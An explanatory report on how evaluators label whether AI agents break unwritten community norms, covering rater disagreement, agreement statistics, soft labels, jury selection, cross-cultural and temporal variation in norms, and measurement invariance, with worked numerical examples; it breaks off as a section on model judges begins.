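Sometimes even a smaller group has no consensus. Romney and colleagues reran the analysis of hot and cold remedies on the 12 informants with positive values. It failed again, and they concluded that the informants had no coherent set of shared beliefs on the subject. If an evaluator gets a similar result from a fair sample of insiders, there was probably no shared norm for the agent to break, and the label should be "contested".

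Passing the test shows only that the raters share a set of answers, not that they know the community's norms. Outsiders who all believe that gamers enjoy insults would pass easily, and so would raters who always say "no breach". The evaluator therefore needs to include insiders in the panel and check whether the outsiders' answers fit the same pattern as the insiders' answers.

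## When raters disagree, what should the label be?

Suppose that five long-standing members and five newcomers on a software project's chat server judge three of an agent's acts.

| Act | Long-standing members who say "breach" | Newcomers who say "breach" | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The agent reposts a member's private message in public | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 9–1 |
| B. The agent mentions its operator's product while answering a question | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 6–4 |
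| C. The agent posts a summary of a long thread that nobody asked for | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5–5 |

Each act needs a label, and the best one depends on why the raters disagree.

### Four causes of disagreement

The newcomer who saw nothing wrong with Act A may have clicked the wrong button. The evaluator should try to remove careless errors like this.

The raters may have disagreed about Act B because they lacked context. Mentioning a product would be fine if the person asking had requested recommendations, and raters who couldn't see the earlier messages had to guess whether that had happened. Alternatively, Act B may be borderline under a norm that all ten raters share. They might all accept a relevant recommendation and object to advertising, but disagree about which one this message is.

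In Act C, every long-standing member objects to the summary and no newcomer does, so the community may be divided about the norm itself. More careful raters would still disagree, and a label that hid their disagreement would be misleading.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides disagreement in a similar way. In its statistical model, a label depends on the item's difficulty, the rater's lasting tendencies, momentary lapses, and what the rater takes the right answer to be. One lasting tendency is strictness. A strict rater may share everyone else's norm and still call more borderline acts breaches.

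### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Asking the same rater again | Adding context | Who disagrees with whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The answer often changes, even on clear acts | Little effect | No pattern, or a few raters against everyone else |
| Missing context | The answer may change | Disagreement shrinks | Raters who know the background against those who don't |
| Borderline act | The answer often changes, but mainly on acts like this one | Little effect | No pattern, or strict raters against lenient ones |
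| Divided community | The answer stays the same | Little effect | One group of members against another |

Repeat ratings measure how stable people's answers are. A toxicity dataset from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, contains about 100,000 of them. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used these to estimate how often raters depart from their own usual answer. If a rater does so with probability p each time, two of their answers differ when exactly one is a departure:

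share of changed answers = 2p(1 − p)

On comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so p, the rate at which they departed from their usual answer, was about 18%. If everyone's usual answer had been "toxic", lapses at that rate would have produced a split of about 82–18. The actual split was much closer to even, so most of the disagreement on these comments was stable.

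Asking raters for reasons also helps. Chew and colleagues tested their model on data from four people who had labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first. The four had also explained each label. Two months later, they judged whether all the labels and explanations were valid, without knowing who had written them. The verdicts varied most with the judge's strictness (a variance of 1.16) and the item (0.94). A smaller part of the variance (0.23) depended on the pairing of labeler and judge, which the researchers take as evidence of different interpretations. But in four of the 16 pairings, people judged their own answers, so this part may also reflect a tendency to approve one's own answers.

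Collecting context can take a lot of work, so it makes sense to add it where raters feel unsure. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) measured raters' own uncertainty separately from disagreement between them. For the 10% of online comments about which raters were most unsure, added context reduced that uncertainty by 25.7%. For the 10% with the most disagreement, guidelines from a discussion among raters reduced disagreement by 11.2%. Giving context for every comment increased disagreement by 3.5%, perhaps because some people became surer of opposite views.

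An evaluator who tries this should also re-rate some acts without new context, because the items that look most uncertain in one round tend to look less uncertain in the next even if nothing is added. When the aim is to measure a community's norms, discussion also has the drawback that it can bring ten raters to an agreement the other members never reached.

The evaluator can check whether a split follows group membership by calculating how often it would happen by chance. If tenure didn't affect the answers on Act C, five "breach" votes would divide the panel perfectly by tenure only 2 times in 252, or 0.8% of the time. The evaluator should choose the groupings in advance, because trying enough of them will eventually produce a neat split by chance.

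A rating scale can also help distinguish borderline acts from those that polarize raters. If ten raters score an act from 1 to 5 and all choose 3, the act is probably borderline. If five choose 1 and five choose 5, the average is still 3, but the panel is polarized. Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024) propose a measure of polarization based on how far the distribution of ratings is from having a single peak.

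Even when raters split perfectly by tenure, the newcomers may simply not know the norm yet, rather than hold an opposing one. The evaluator can ask them what most long-standing members would think of the summary. If they answer "they'd hate it, but I don't mind", the community is divided, but if they are surprised to hear that anyone objects, they didn't know the norm.

### What an agreement coefficient shows

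Researchers often summarize disagreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, it corrects for chance, but it works with any number of raters and with missing answers:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

When there are two possible answers and each act has the same number of raters, D_o is the share of pairs of answers about the same act that differ. D_e is the share we would expect to differ if all the answers were shuffled randomly among the acts. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

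Ten raters form 45 pairs. Of these pairs, 9 disagree on the first act, 24 on the second and 25 on the third, so the observed disagreement, D_o, is 58/135, or 0.43. Of the 30 answers, 20 are "breach" and 10 are "no breach", so the disagreement expected by chance, D_e, is 0.46. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.43/0.46, or about 0.07.

With a value this low, knowing which act two people judged barely helps to predict whether they agreed. The value doesn't identify the cause of the disagreement. Calculated separately for each group, alpha is 0.19 for the long-standing members and 0.38 for the newcomers, because each group is unanimous about Act C. Three acts are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the same comparison on a few hundred acts could reveal a divided community.

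Alpha can also be low because breaches are rare. Suppose two raters judge 100 acts. Both say "no breach" to 94 and "breach" to one, and they disagree about five. They agree 95% of the time, but alpha is only 0.26. The percentage alone would also mislead, because they agree on only one of the six acts that either rater called a breach. Gordon and colleagues describe a study of 24,000 tweets in which the coders' agreement score was 92%. A majority of coders called only 5% of the tweets hate speech, and all of them did so for only 1.3%.

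A low alpha can accurately reflect real disagreement among members, so it is not in itself a reason to discard the data.

### Treatments that assume one right answer

Majority vote works well when each act has one right answer and raters make independent mistakes. If five raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time, and adding more raters raises that further.

When the disagreement is real, a majority label doesn't show how narrow the majority was. Acts A and B are both labeled "breach", but if 60% of all members object to Act B, another random panel of ten would vote "no breach" 17% of the time and tie 20% of the time. Act C is tied, and if the community is evenly divided on it, any majority produced by adding raters would be due to chance.

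Dawid-Skene estimation, a method from 1979, weights raters by how reliable they seem:

1. Take the majority verdict on each act as a provisional label.
2. For each rater, estimate how often they say "breach" when the label is "breach", and how often when it isn't. Also estimate how common breaches are.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each act was a breach.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

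The method resembles cultural consensus theory but doesn't assume that raters who don't know the answer are equally likely to guess any option. A rater who always says "no breach" does so equally often for breaches and for acceptable acts, so the method gives their vote no weight.

Three acts are too few to estimate error rates reliably, so suppose the ten people have also judged several hundred other acts. From those judgments, the method estimates that long-standing members are right 90% of the time and newcomers 70%, and that 5% of acts are breaches. The starting odds of a breach are then 1 to 19.

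- On Act B, each group has one more vote for "breach" than against. The extra long-standing member multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the extra newcomer by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3. The odds become 21 to 19, a probability of 53%.
- On Act C, each long-standing member multiplies the odds by 9 and each newcomer by 3/7. Together the ten votes multiply them by about 854, which gives a probability of 98%.

The estimated probability of a violation is much higher for Act C, which divided the panel evenly, than for the act that most raters condemned. This is reasonable if the newcomers don't know the norm. But if they know it and reject it, they aren't making five independent mistakes, and the evaluator has in effect let long-standing members decide. If the estimated accuracies were equal, the votes on Act C would cancel out and the probability would return to 5%.

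More accurate labels also don't guarantee a more stable ranking of agents. In simulations for *STABLEVAL* (2026), Dawid-Skene came closer to the true labels than the alternatives, but its ranking of systems wasn't necessarily more stable across different subsets of raters. *STABLEVAL*'s own method, which carries uncertainty about the labels into the ranking, gave more stable rankings on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons on which raters are rarely unanimous. On ConvAbuse, a dataset about abusive language where raters mostly agree, every method gave similar rankings. An evaluator can therefore use a simple vote where agreement is high.

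### Treatments that keep the disagreement

A soft label records the share of raters who gave each verdict. Acts A, B and C get 90%, 60% and 50% "breach". The evaluator must assume that the panel is a fair sample and that most answers are stable. Even then, ten raters give only a rough estimate, since a 6–4 vote is compatible with anything from 31% to 83% of members objecting. The soft label for Act C also doesn't show that the raters split by tenure.

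Evaluators need different scores for judges that predict soft labels. The usual calibration error checks whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites an argument that this measure is ill-defined when raters genuinely disagree, because no single answer is right. One alternative is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the prediction and each rater's answer, with "breach" as 1 and "no breach" as 0. A lower score is better. On Act B, a judge that predicts 60% scores 0.24, and one that predicts 100% scores 0.40. A judge gets its best score by predicting the true share of raters who answered "breach".

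Predicting how people will disagree about a label is difficult. In the 2025 Learning With Disagreements contest, 15 teams submitted systems that tried to do this on four datasets (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). For the largest dataset, 506 people judged whether the replies in over 18,000 short Twitter and Reddit exchanges, in nine languages, were ironic. The best system's predictions of the share of raters who would call a reply ironic were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that gave every reply the same prediction. Part of that error was unavoidable because only about five people rated each reply. If 30% of people would call a reply ironic, the share in a random panel of five differs from 30% by about 17 points on average.

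The contest also asked systems to predict each person's answer. On the irony data, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. Systems did much better on the sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues analyzed, where the lowest error was 12%, compared with a baseline of 35%. But only four people had labeled those pairs, and the leading systems used the labelers' written explanations, which may have partly revealed the answers.

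The three leading teams all predicted each rater's answers first, then derived the soft labels from those predictions. This assumes that a person's past answers help predict their next ones. In one team's tests, examples of a rater's earlier answers helped a great deal and demographic details made almost no difference, though another team did benefit from using nationality and ethnicity. An older study, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, found that tuning a toxicity classifier to each person improved accuracy by 86%, compared with 22% for tuning it to demographic groups.

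Everyone in the contest's test data also appeared in the training data, so an evaluator can't assume that the same methods would predict a new member's judgments.

Simple methods sometimes work better than elaborate ones. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large comparison from 2025 in which the best results came from two simple strategies, training a model on soft labels or on each rater's answer as a separate example.

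### Choosing whose votes count

If groups of members disagree, the evaluator has to decide how much weight each group gets. A majority vote leaves this to whoever happened to join the panel. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make it an explicit choice:

1. A model learns from past ratings to predict how each individual rater would judge a new item.
2. The evaluator specifies a jury, such as four long-standing members and one newcomer.
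3. The system draws many juries that fit this description from the modeled raters and predicts each juror's answer.
4. It reports the median jury's verdict and how often the juries differed.

The researchers trained the system on 107,620 comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individuals' ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which gave the same prediction for every rater, was off by 0.90. A version that knew only raters' group memberships was off by 0.81, so membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement.

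Eighteen moderators, mostly from Discord, then designed juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 cases the researchers could analyze, the juries had a larger share of non-White and non-binary people than the original pool of raters. Their verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 14% of comments, though some of those differences may come from the better model rather than the choice of jurors.

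Suppose the models predict all ten of the chat server's raters correctly. A jury of four long-standing members and one newcomer always finds a breach in Act C, and a jury of one long-standing member and four newcomers never does. The composition makes no difference on Act B because the two groups voted alike, and 76% of juries find a breach either way.

Specifying the jury's composition makes the choice of whose views count visible but doesn't justify it. An evaluator who wanted a low breach count could fill the jury with newcomers. To guard against this, the evaluator should fix the composition before seeing any verdicts, explain it, and report how the results change under other reasonable juries. A jury also can't represent people who never rated anything, so giving seats to long-standing members won't add their view if none of them took part.

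### Setting contested acts aside

An evaluator can also label an act "contested" when agreement falls below a set level and leave it out of the main score. Pavlopoulos and Likas similarly put polarized texts in a separate class and trained a classifier to recognize that class alongside the ordinary ones.

The table shows each treatment's result for the three acts. Percentages in the Dawid-Skene rows are probabilities of a breach. The equal-accuracy row assumes that every rater is right 80% of the time.

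| Treatment | Act A (9–1) | Act B (6–4) | Act C (5–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Breach | Breach | Tie |
| Dawid-Skene, long-standing members more accurate | Over 99% | 53% | 98% |
| Dawid-Skene, equal accuracy | Over 99% | 46% | 5% |
| Soft label | 90% breach | 60% breach | 50% breach |
| Modeling each rater | Breach for all but one newcomer | Breach for three people in each group | Breach for long-standing members, no breach for newcomers |
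| Jury of four long-standing members and one newcomer | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Jury of one long-standing member and four newcomers | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| "Contested" below 80% agreement | Breach | Contested | Contested |

In a 2021 study, Gordon and colleagues criticized the practice of dropping disputed items because it removes the most difficult cases from the test, even though they will still come up in use. Dropping them can also make an agent look better than it is. Suppose two agents each perform 100 acts and commit five clear breaches, but one also has five contested acts and the other has 30. If the report counts only clear breaches, the agents look equally good. If it also counts every contested act as a possible breach, the ranges are 5% to 10% for one and 5% to 35% for the other. The evaluator should publish both figures and say whether the contested acts were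 borderline or divided the community.

### The highest score a judge can reach

Disagreement also limits how well any judge can score. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) proposes comparing a classifier with one rater at a time. On the three acts, the best single verdicts are "breach" for A, "breach" for B and either answer for C. They match a randomly chosen rater 90%, 60% and 50% of the time, so the average is

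(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.67

A judge that gives one verdict per act can be expected to score at most 67%, so a score of 60% would be 90% of the maximum. Two randomly chosen panel members agree with each other only 57% of the time.

If the judge knew the tenure of the rater whose answer it had to predict, it could get Act C right every time, which would raise the ceiling to an average of 83%. Scoring against majority labels hides the limit, because the same best verdicts would score 100% on Acts A and B even though four raters in ten disagree with the verdict on B.

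In 2021, Gordon and colleagues measured this effect on real data. They used repeat ratings, or statistical estimates where there were none, to remove answers that raters would probably change if asked again. For example, if a rater has an 18% chance of a lapse, a 6–4 vote becomes a stable split of about 65–35. They then compared a classifier's verdicts with each person's remaining answer.

On the Jigsaw toxicity data, published classifiers had reached an AUC of 0.95 against majority labels, but an imaginary classifier that always gave the majority's answer would reach only 0.73 against individuals' stable answers. On other tasks, the highest possible accuracy against such answers was 63% for judging the credibility of articles, 80% for rating adult content, and 99.7% for identifying which sense of a word a sentence used.

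These figures and classifiers are now out of date, but the ceilings come from disagreement among raters, so a newer model giving one verdict per comment could not exceed them on the same data. The ceilings are estimates, though. In a check on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times, the correction closed 27% of the gap in accuracy and 36% of the gap in AUC between ordinary labels and people's most frequent answers.

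### Someone still has to decide

One objection to keeping disagreement in the label is that a moderator must either remove a post or leave it up, and "60% breach" doesn't determine which. Gordon and colleagues raise this objection to models that predict soft labels. Even if a model predicts the split perfectly, the moderator must still choose a single action that some people will reject.

An evaluator can record the disagreement and apply a decision rule afterwards. Suppose moderators think removing a post that a member accepts is three times as bad as leaving up one that a member objects to. Removal is then justified only if more than 75% of members object, so they would remove Act A and leave up B and C. A stricter community with a threshold of 55% would also remove B. Both communities can use the same soft labels. Majority labels would be the same for A and B, so moderators couldn't use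 them to apply the 75% rule.

The objection still partly applies to testing judges. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* points out that scores for soft labels measure how well a prediction matches the raters' distribution, not how good the resulting decisions are. With a threshold of 50%, a judge that predicts 45% when 55% of members object is 10 points off but makes the wrong decision, while one that predicts 60% when 95% object is 35 points off but makes the right one. An evaluator whose labels will guide enforcement should therefore report decision errors as well.

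No threshold can settle what to do about Act C, because the community's old and new members disagree and each group makes up half the panel. Keeping or removing the post would overrule one of them. If the members haven't yet decided whether unrequested summaries are acceptable, the accurate label is "contested", even if a moderator has to decide today whether to keep the post.

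## How should labels allow for differences between cultures and over time?

Suppose an agent sends an unsolicited private message to every newcomer in an international gaming community whose members live in two regions, A and B. In region A, 40% of members think the messages break a norm, and in region B, 80% do. The majority verdict then depends on how many raters the evaluator recruits from each region.

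| Panel | Share who see a breach | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 80% A, 20% B | 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48% | No breach |
| 75% A, 25% B | 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% = 50% | Tie |
| 70% A, 30% B | 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% = 52% | Breach |

Opinions are the same in every row, so the label changes only because of who was recruited. To prevent this, the evaluator can ask enough people in each group and weight each group's answer by its share of the membership. If 15% of members belong to group B, the weighted figure is 46%, whichever panel supplied the answers.

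Weighting doesn't remove sampling error, though. With 70 raters from A and 30 from B, the 52% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, and reducing that to 2 points would take roughly 2,000 raters. A better label here is "contested", with the 40% and 80% reported separately, because those figures don't depend on how many raters come from each group.

### How much everyday norms differ between countries

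The 40-point gap in this example is probably larger than most real ones. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate it is to do things like argue, flirt or eat in ten situations, such as a funeral or a job interview. The ratings varied far more between situations than between societies.

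Norms were more permissive overall in societies where people put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. This priority was weakest in Ethiopia and strongest in Sweden, and the researchers' model implies that the two countries' ratings of appropriateness differ by about 0.9 points on a six-point scale. But the more permissive societies were relatively strict about inconsiderate behavior.

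People largely agreed about what was wrong with each behavior. Judgments of which behaviors were inconsiderate correlated at 0.92 between the more and less individualistic halves of the sample. Raters from two countries may therefore agree that the agent's messages are inconsiderate but disagree about whether that makes them unacceptable. However, none of the ten situations was online, and over half of the participants were students.

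### How people react to a breach

If an evaluator relies on members' reactions, differences in how people respond to a breach may matter more than differences in the norms. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 22,863 people, again mostly students. For each of ten scenarios, such as someone singing in a library or using up a shared resource, participants rated how appropriate the behavior was and how appropriate it would be to respond by making an angry remark, gossiping, avoiding the person in future, or doing nothing.

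In almost every country, the worse people thought the behavior was, the more they accepted all three sanctions. But doing nothing got the highest rating in 31 countries, and an angry remark did in the other 26. In 17 of those 31 countries, gossip was the highest-rated sanction, and in Thailand it was avoidance. Gossip tended to be more acceptable where avoidance and physical confrontation were less acceptable. People's reports of how they actually respond correlated moderately with these ratings (0.40 to 0.60).

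An evaluator who counts public rebukes could therefore miss a norm that members enforce through gossip. One remedy is to estimate how often clear breaches by human members draw a public rebuke. If the rate is 40% on one server and 5% on another, an agent with 20 rebukes on the first and 2 on the second has committed about 50 and 40 breaches, a much smaller difference than in the raw counts. This calculation assumes that members rebuke agents as readily as they rebuke people.

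Smaller studies also found differences in how people react to breaches and interpret others' reactions. In *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions*, Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues (2023) surveyed 398 people and found that participants in China exerted more social control over uncivil people than those in the United Kingdom. In *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms*, participants in Germany, Israel and the United States took a group's anger as a stronger sign of a violation than its sadness, while Greek participants treated the two alike. The effect of country was small, but it is another reason to ask raters for a verdict before showing them the replies.

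### What studies of raters found

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) also compares groups of raters directly. In the first part, 173 people in India and the United States judged the safety of 990 chatbot conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each conversation. In the second, 104 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, after the researchers had removed 19 other raters for careless work.

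The clearest gap in the second part was between experts and the crowd. An expert's verdict differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on only 4%. Random mistakes probably wouldn't be so one-sided, so the experts were probably applying a stricter standard. But *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* cites a study of hate speech in which amateurs labeled more text as hateful than experts did, so an evaluator can't assume that experts are always stricter.

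For *D3CODE* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries across eight regions to rate how offensive 4,554 social media comments were. Raters in China, Brazil and Egypt gave significantly different labels from the rest. The researchers chose half of the comments because people were likely to disagree about them, so differences in ordinary threads may be smaller.

Each comment had at least three raters per region. That is enough to compare regions over thousands of comments, but not to tell what one region thinks of a single comment, because a majority of three raters depends too much on chance.

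Newer projects often use small local panels. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) has three raters judge whether a model's response suits the local culture, separately from whether it is safe, because a safe response can still break local etiquette. Agreement among raters in Bangladesh and Singapore was above 0.91, where 1 is the maximum, but three people can agree with each other without the rest of their country agreeing. *GENDIS* (2026), which covers 3,200 YouTube comments from each of India, Kenya and Nigeria, warns that its small panels can't fully represent those countries.

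Small panels can also differ in more than nationality. *JuICE* (2026), a test of how well models spot cultural errors, sensibly required raters to have spent at least half their lives in the country and to speak its main language. But 13 of the 14 Bangladeshi raters were men, and 9 of the 10 Korean raters were women. If those two panels disagreed about an act, gender could explain the disagreement as well as country could.

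### Does the question mean the same thing to everyone?

Even with well-matched panels, a difference in ratings reflects a difference in norms only if the question means the same thing to each group. This is called measurement invariance, and D3CODE contains a hint that it can fail. All the comments were in English, yet raters in North America chose "I do not understand this message" 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. The North Americans may have been more willing to admit confusion, since they are unlikely to have understood English less well. If so, more of the African raters' answers were guesses.

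A simple model shows what has to stay the same. For a rater in group g,

rating = τ_g + λ_g × disapproval + error

Here τ_g is the group's starting point on the scale and λ_g is how much its ratings rise as disapproval rises. Researchers usually test for invariance in three stages:

1. **Configural invariance.** Questions that measure one attitude in group A also measure one attitude in group B.
2. **Metric invariance.** λ is the same in both groups, so a one-point difference between two raters in group A reflects the same difference in disapproval as it would in group B.
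3. **Scalar invariance.** τ is the same too, so the evaluator can compare the groups' averages.

Suppose both groups disapprove of the agent's messages at level 2 and λ is 1 for both. Group B's word for "inappropriate" is milder, so people agree to it more easily, and τ is 2 for group B but 1 for group A. Group A then averages 3 and group B averages 4. An evaluator who labels anything above 3.5 a breach would find a breach only for group B, although both groups disapprove equally.

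For this test, the evaluator asks several questions about the same attitude, such as whether the messages were inappropriate, whether they were annoying and whether someone should tell the agent to stop. The evaluator then fits the model twice, first letting τ and λ differ between groups and then forcing them to be equal. If the second version fits much worse, at least one question works differently in the two groups. The nine questions that Eriksson and colleagues used in 2025 to measure moral priorities passed the configural stage, but some were biased between societies, so the researchers advise caution about comparisons that rely on them.

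The test can't show why a question works differently. Group B may have a different word for "inappropriate", or it may object more to that aspect of the act. Asking a few raters to explain their answers in their own words can help show which is true. Translating the questions back into the original language, as the 2021 survey did for 30 languages, catches some wording problems before raters see the questions.

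Groups can also differ in how readily they use the ends of a scale. The 2021 survey corrected for this by shifting each person's ratings so that everyone had the same average. But the correction also removes real differences if one group disapproves of more things than another. It would have erased the finding in the 2025 data that some societies are more permissive overall.

Alternatively, the evaluator can add a few acts, some mild and some serious, that both groups should judge alike. If group B also rates those a point higher, the gap on the agent's messages probably comes from how group B uses the scale. The evaluator first needs an independent reason to think the groups agree about the added acts, such as similar rates of removal.

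### Whose norms count in an international community?

Once the evaluator trusts the ratings, someone must still decide how to combine them. Suppose the gaming community has 800 members in group A and 200 in group B, but group B writes 60% of the messages. If each member counts equally, the share of ratings that call the act a breach is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48%, and the label is "no breach". If the groups are weighted by messages, the share is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 80% = 64%, and the label is "breach".

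If the target is "most members would disapprove", each member should count once. But many of the 800 may never open the channel where the agent was active. The people who use that channel have a better claim to decide what is acceptable there, because they have to live with the conduct and the agent encountered their expectations. If the two groups mostly use separate channels in their own languages, the evaluator should label the act by the norms of the channel where it happened.

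If the groups talk to each other every day, they may have developed a shared norm that neither has at home. For example, members might avoid sarcasm because it kept causing misunderstandings. To find such norms, the evaluator has to ask members what they expect of each other in this community rather than what people in their countries find acceptable.

Nationality is a poor substitute for membership in the community. A Brazilian who has never contributed to Matplotlib knows less about its norms than a regular contributor from Norway. Jokes that are welcome on one subreddit get removed on another, even when both have mostly American users. People from the same region also differ in their values. When Davani and colleagues sorted raters into six groups by their moral values, each region's raters fell into several of the groups.

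Nationality doesn't reliably identify the culture a person knows best. For *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025), researchers selected many of their raters by nationality, then asked them which culture they were most familiar with. Researchers can also deliberately leave disagreement out of country-level labels. CASA, the test of shopping and forum agents in *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024), excludes norms that people within a country dispute.

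Nationality is still worth recording. A local rater may recognize an insult or a political reference that other members miss. In a forum for one city, most members may share a nationality. But the evaluator should recruit raters by membership first, then check whether members from different countries give different answers.

### Cultural Compass

Instead of using a panel, some evaluations check an AI system's behavior against lists of norms from many countries. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording six things about each norm on such a list. The table shows them for a norm attributed to Canada, that people shouldn't bring up personal wealth, relationships or politics uninvited.

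| Dimension | What it records | Canadian example |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural context | The society or subculture that has the norm | Canada |
| Situational context | Whether it applies generally or in certain situations | Personal conversations |
| Interactional context | Whether it applies between people, between a person and an AI, or both | Both |
| Domain of conduct | Whether it concerns behavior, belief or language | Language |
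| Mode of articulation | Whether it is worded as a command or a description | Both |
| Basis of adherence | Whether people follow it because of formal rules or informal pressure | Informal pressure |

What counts as a violation depends on whether the norm applies between people or between a person and an AI. According to the list that Cheng and colleagues used, Egyptian guests leave a little food on the plate to show appreciation. A chatbot can't break that norm, but it can tell a visitor to finish everything. The researchers therefore count a violation of a norm between people when the AI encourages or justifies a user's breach, and a violation of a norm between a person and an AI when the AI's own way of talking breaks it. The same norm may also apply differently in the two cases, since people may expect an AI to be more deferential than a person.

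Their method for finding violations in open conversation has four steps:

1. For each norm, generate 40 prompts. These combine four things a user might want, such as advice or an explanation, with five scenarios, one of which has nothing to do with the norm. Each prompt has one version that names the country and one that doesn't.
2. Get a model's response to each prompt.
3. Have a model judge pick out the norms on the list that are relevant to the prompt.
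4. Have another model judge decide whether the response violates any of them, treating norms between people separately from norms between a person and an AI.

The table shows the violation rates for the three models that the researchers tested in 2025. Newer models have since replaced all three.

| Model | Norms between people, country not named | Norms between people, country named | Person–AI norms, country not named | Person–AI norms, country named |
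|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Naming the country helped only Gemini, and mainly with norms between people. All three models had lower violation rates for Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China or South Korea. But Cheng and colleagues did not have human experts check the judges, so the gap could come from differences in the judges' knowledge of each country. This is a serious possibility because, in *VideoNorms* (2025), people who checked draft annotations of norms in television shows changed 18% to 26% of the entries for American shows and 42% to 53% for Chinese ones.

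The taxonomy may be more useful to an evaluator than the violation rates. Its cultural context can be a subculture, so an evaluator could list a single gaming server there instead of a country. Under interactional context, the evaluator also has to specify whether members apply a norm to each other, to AI systems or to both. Most existing lists cover only norms between people.

### Dating and re-rating labels

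Norms change over time as well as differing between groups. In the 2025 study, Eriksson and colleagues compared their ratings with ratings that another team collected in 22 of the same societies between 2000 and 2003. Most norms had barely changed, but the changes that did occur were similar around the world. Averaged over the ten situations, crying had become more acceptable in every society, by 0.56 points on the six-point scale. Flirting had become less acceptable by 0.34 points, and its rating had risen in only 18% of societies.

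Norms for AI agents probably change faster. Since February 2026, for example, Matplotlib has posted a rule that reserves beginners' tasks for people.

Each label should record the date of the act and the date of the rating. The question put to raters should also specify a time, because someone who judges a 2026 post in 2028 may apply the standards of 2028. To judge the old act, the evaluator should ask, "Would most members have disapproved when the agent posted this?", although people may not remember what they used to think. To test a new agent, the evaluator should ask, "Would most members disapprove if an agent posted this today?" The evaluator should keep both answers instead of overwriting the old label.

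Re-rating a random sample of old acts each year shows whether the labels are still usable. Some answers will change even if the norm hasn't, so the evaluator needs to know how often people change their answers over two weeks. If 18% of answers change in two weeks and 24% change in a year, only the extra 6 points suggest that something has shifted. The evaluator should also re-rate the relevant acts after a new rule, a change of moderators or a public argument about agents.

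### A changed norm or a changed panel?

Suppose the gaming community's raters judge the agent's messages again a year later, and the new ratings differ from the old ones. The members may have changed their minds, or the evaluator may have asked different people. The evaluator can distinguish between these explanations if they recorded each rater's group.

| | Panel | Group A | Group B | Share who see a breach |
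|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 70% A, 30% B | 40% | 80% | 52% |
| Second year | 80% A, 20% B | 35% | 75% | 43% |

The share of the panel that disapproves fell by 9 points, from 52% to 43%. If opinions within each group had stayed the same, the second year's panel would have given 48%, so the change in the panel's makeup accounts for 4 points of the fall. The other 5 points come from lower disapproval within both groups.

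The evaluator should also compare the panel's makeup with the community's. If many people from group A joined during the year and the new panel reflects that, the community's norm may have shifted by the full 9 points, even though some of the shift came from new members. If the membership stayed the same, the 4 points that came from the change in the panel's makeup are an error that weighting can correct.

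Raters can differ in ways that nobody recorded, so it helps to ask some of the original raters again. If their answers stay the same but new raters answer differently, the panel or the membership has probably changed. If both groups' answers shift in the same direction, the norm has probably changed, provided that the wording was identical and the question still means the same thing to people. This second condition is measurement invariance again, between years instead of countries, and acts that should get the same verdict every year can help to check it.

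The 20-year comparison shows how much the choice of raters can matter. Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for age and gender, but one of their estimates still changed direction when they excluded people who had failed an attention check. It went from norms becoming slightly more permissive about behavior that is inconsiderate only in certain situations to norms becoming stricter about it.

The comparison also covers only two dates, so it can't show whether norms changed gradually or all at once. An evaluator has the same problem if an agent acted in June and raters called such acts acceptable in January but a breach in December. The label should be "unknown" unless threads or moderation records from around June show which norm applied then.

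## Can a model judge tell that an unwritten norm was broken?

Human panels are slow and expensive, so many evaluators instead use a model judge, which is a language model that reads an act and labels it. How well this works depends on how much the evaluator tells the judge. Suppose an agent posts a comment in r/explainlikeimfive that only says thanks. If the evaluator explains that members object to such comments and asks whether this is one, the judge only has to apply the norm. If the evaluator just shows the judge the thread and asks whether the agent broke any norm, the judge also has to identify the norm, and the thread may contain no evidence of it.

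Researchers have mostly tested judges on applying norms. Most of the evidence about finding norms comes from tests of agents, which usually have to work out a norm before they can follow it.

### Judges that already have the norm

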